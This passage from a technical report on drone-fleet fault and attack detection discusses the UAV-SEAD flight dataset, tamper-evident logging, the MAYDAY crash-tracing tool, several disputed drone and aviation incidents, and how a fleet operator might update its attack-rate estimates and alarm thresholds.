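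Real recordings can supply part of such a test. UAV-SEAD, which Kabaoglu and Sariel published in February 2026, contains 52 hours of flight recordings from four-rotor drones in six configurations, all with the PX4 autopilot. Most of the flights were indoors, in places such as warehouses, sports halls and hangars. Human experts sorted the flights by comparing sensor readings with one another and with the drone's commands.

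| Class | Flights | Time labelled as anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | None |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 minutes |
| External position (such as camera-based positioning) | 197 | 77 minutes |
| Global position (satellite) | 41 | 36 minutes |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 minutes |
| Uncategorised | 141 | Not labelled |

A few flights belong to more than one class. Normal flights make up 64% of flights; the paper's figure of 71.91% is their share of flight time. The labelled anomalies take up less than 5% of the recorded time, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 95% of the time.

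Unlike most similar collections, UAV-SEAD contains no injected faults or attacks. RflyMAD, for example, has 5,629 cases with injected faults, but only 497 are real flights. Natural anomalies can be much stranger than injected ones. In one UAV-SEAD flight, the drone's thrust and distance sensor both indicated a change in height, but the navigation filter treated the change as noise and kept its old estimate. A layer that relied on the filter would have flagged the working distance sensor as faulty.

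UAV-SEAD has no attack class, however, so it cannot show whether a layer tells faults from attacks. Only about four and a half hours of its data include satellite positions. Its labels mark regions of interest, not exact start and end times, so they cannot be used to measure time to verdict precisely. The normal flights total only 38 hours, so a detector that raised no false alarms in them could still, at the 95% confidence limit, raise about 31 a day in the invented fleet.

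### Keeping logs out of an intruder's reach

Testing cannot anticipate every incident, so the company also needs records that survive one. Bulusu counts poor forensic visibility, meaning too little evidence of what happened across software and hardware, among the four main gaps in research on these systems. For the invented fleet, a useful set of records would be:

- sensor values as they leave the sensor, including the satellite receiver's signal power
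- every command, with its signature and time, as recorded by both the drone and the ground station
- logins, and changes to settings or software
- attestation results
- the layer's alarms, evidence and verdicts, and the operators' answers.

The drone should copy these to a separate recorder that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. It should also send the most important records to a server with its own accounts, because a recorder on board may be lost with the drone.

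A hash chain can reveal tampering with a log after it is recorded. The recorder calculates hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ + recordₖ), where H is a hash function and + joins the two pieces. Changing record 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it. If the recorder has already sent some of those hashes to the server, the altered log will no longer match them. The chain does not show that a record was true when the recorder stored it. A compromised autopilot can log a false position, so the recorder should take its values directly from the sensors.

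### Tracing a crash to the program code

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, a system that traces a drone crash from the flight path back to the code that caused it. MAYDAY looks for mistakes in how the autopilot carries out its control rules, such as a missing limit on a setting.

An autopilot contains a chain of controllers. One compares the drone's position with its target and calculates the speed it needs, the next turns that speed into an acceleration, and so on to the motors. Before the flight, MAYDAY maps these quantities to variables in the program and adds code that records how the program handles them. After a crash, the investigation has four steps:

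1. Find the first controller that went wrong, for example because the actual speed departed from the target speed.
2. Use the map to infer whether the error came from a sensor, a mission order or a setting.
3. Follow the program log backwards from that moment to the original input.
4. List the code that the bad value passed through, for a person to inspect.

In one simulated accident, a drone picked up a package and its operator raised the gain of the speed controller to cope with the weight. The gain is the number by which the controller multiplies the speed error. At a steady speed the error was almost zero, so even a badly chosen gain did no harm. Then the drone made a right-angle turn and had to accelerate from 0 to 5 metres per second in the new direction. The error grew large, the controller overreacted and the drone crashed. MAYDAY traced the problem to the gain command, 9,329 control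 cycles before the speed first went wrong, and narrowed the code to inspect to 89 lines. In those lines, the researchers found that the program accepted any gain without checking it.

In another case, an operator slowed a drone to 15 centimetres per second to film a site. The program should have rejected any speed below 20, but it checked the wrong variable. It accepted the order and then ignored every later change of speed. An operator could easily have mistaken the fault for a hijacking.

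MAYDAY narrowed the search to the right code in all ten simulated accidents, each based on a real bug in the ArduPilot autopilot, and left 22 to 137 lines to read. Those lines amounted to 7 to 50 basic blocks (short runs of instructions without a branch), while a method without the program log left more than 4,000 blocks every time. On a real drone, the extra recording took an average of 3.3% of the time allowed for each task, and no task missed its deadline.

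The results are impressive, but the researchers chose accidents of the type that MAYDAY handles, and they assume that investigators recover complete and unaltered logs. They write that MAYDAY is fundamentally unsuited to investigating fake satellite signals and other physical attacks, because the cause then lies outside the program.

Finding the bug does not show whether there was an attack either. Kim and colleagues point out that every accident they studied could be caused accidentally or deliberately. A careless operator and an intruder could send the same dangerous gain, and MAYDAY would trace both cases to the same lines of code. Investigators would need the command and login records to tell who sent it.

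Detailed logs are also large. MAYDAY produces up to 1.3 gigabytes in half an hour, or about a terabyte a day for the invented fleet. The fleet's ordinary flight logs total about 22 gigabytes a day. The company could send the ordinary logs to the ground and keep the detailed ones on board until someone needs them.

Newer autopilots may contain machine-learning models, which have no faulty line of code to find. An attacker can tamper with a model's training so that a hidden trigger later makes it fail. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating whether a tampered model caused a crash. According to Georgia Tech, where the researchers developed the tool, a crash may destroy the onboard computer and the data investigators need. Attestation would not help if the company had approved the tampered model.

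### Four disputed causes

On 10 November 2011, an Illinois intelligence centre reported that someone with a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. A week later, Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the attack appeared to be part of a larger intrusion at a software supplier. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) gives the findings of the federal team that examined the logs, inspected the site and interviewed staff. On 23 November, the team announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion.

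The Russian login was genuine but harmless. *Illinois water plant ‘hack’ was a false alarm* (Parish, 2011), which summarises an investigation by Wired, reports that it came from a contractor who had helped set up the system and was on holiday in Russia. A phone call to the account's owner could have cleared it up. The discovery of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged industrial equipment, probably contributed to the false alarm, since it had made people much more alert to such attacks, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs US pours water on the idea* describes. The federal team had rejected an attack as the cause of the pump's failure but had still not established why it failed.

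The right public verdict on the loss of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone a few weeks later is still "undetermined." In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought the aircraft down. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance drone the week before, and US officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer then told a US newspaper that Iran had cut the drone's communications and used counterfeit satellite signals to make it land. Iran displayed a largely intact aircraft, which proves that it had the drone but not how it got it. Fifteen years later, neither government has published flight records that would settle the cause.

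On 1 March 2025, airline crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received collision warnings about aircraft that nobody could see. CBS News' *Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts* counted at least 12 affected crews in the radio recordings, with six incidents in 11 minutes. Three flights broke off their landings. The warnings looked like false alarms, but a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board said he had never heard of several planes receiving such warnings in the same place.

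The explanation became public 26 days later. Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed tests of equipment meant to stop drones. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the FAA traced the alerts by analysing radio signals. The letter says that the FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits. The Secret Service denied testing anything that day, according to Ewing, in *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's radio analysis is the stronger evidence about the source of the interference, but the denial leaves some doubt about who was responsible. An adjudication layer that saw the same symptom in many aircraft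 at once might well have suspected an attack, even though the interference came from defensive equipment.

On 7 May 2026, fishermen found a sea drone carrying explosives in a cave on the Greek island of Lefkada. Reuters' *Greece investigating Ukrainian-made naval drone found in island cave* gave the first explanations, that someone had meant it for ships carrying Russian oil or that it had drifted after a signal failure. To Vima's *Lefkada what the drones GPS tells about its origin* reported that fishermen had seen it moving in circles, apparently with nobody steering it. Eight days after the discovery, investigators believed a technical failure had sent it off course, according to Cyprus Mail's *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* (2026).

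*Greek Probe Points to Malfunction in Sea Drone Incident* (in.gr, 2026) reports that investigators took the drone apart and studied its remaining fuel and stored data, some of which they had not yet decoded. At first they thought it had not travelled far, but To Vima later reported that its satellite-position records led back to waters south of Italy. The malfunction finding did not change, though outsiders cannot check it because, according to Parapolitika, the military report is classified.

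Ukraine at first denied any link to the drone. About a month after its discovery, Ukraine apologised and blamed circumstances caused by Russian aggression, according to *Maritime Tension* (Dubovyk, 2026). That wording could refer to jamming, a breakdown or the war in general, so it does not confirm the Greek finding. Interference can also cause equipment to fail, and the public evidence does not rule that out here.

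### Changing the layer after an investigation

A confirmed cause should change the layer's assumed rates, but one bad month should not replace everything the company believed before. A simple rule treats the original estimate as past experience. The invented company assumed one attack per 50,000 flight hours. If it then confirms n attacks in T hours, the new rate is

(1 + n) ÷ (50,000 + T)

Suppose the fleet flies 36,400 hours in three months and suffers three confirmed attacks. Combining this with the earlier estimate gives a new rate of 4 ÷ 86,400, or one attack per 21,600 hours, which is 2.3 times the old rate. With the costs assumed earlier, the layer should treat every persistent alarm as a possible attack once the rate reaches about three and a half times the original, so its response does not change yet. Using only the three months of data would have given a rate just over four times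 the original and changed the response.

The calculation should also include undetermined incidents, because skilful attacks are probably among the hardest cases to resolve. If the company has two such incidents, it should calculate the rate twice, first counting neither as an attack and then counting both. Counting both gives 6 ÷ 86,400, about three and a half times the original rate. This shows that the company's response depends on those two cases, so they deserve more investigation.

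Findings should also change how much weight the layer gives each clue. The earlier example put the chance that nearby drones share a jump at 0.01 if the cause is a fault or false alarm. An event like the one in Washington shows that harmless equipment can affect many machines together. If the company raised that chance to 0.05, the probability that a persistent jump shared by nearby drones came from an attack would fall from 42.0% to 12.7%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold for guarding against one.

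Alarm thresholds need more caution because an attacker could cause false alarms to get the company to raise them. The company should first replay its stored flights, faults and staged attacks with the new threshold and count the faults and attacks the monitor would miss. It should leave some of those recordings out when choosing the threshold, or the test will overstate how well the threshold works. A few drones can then use the new threshold for several weeks before the rest of the fleet adopts it.
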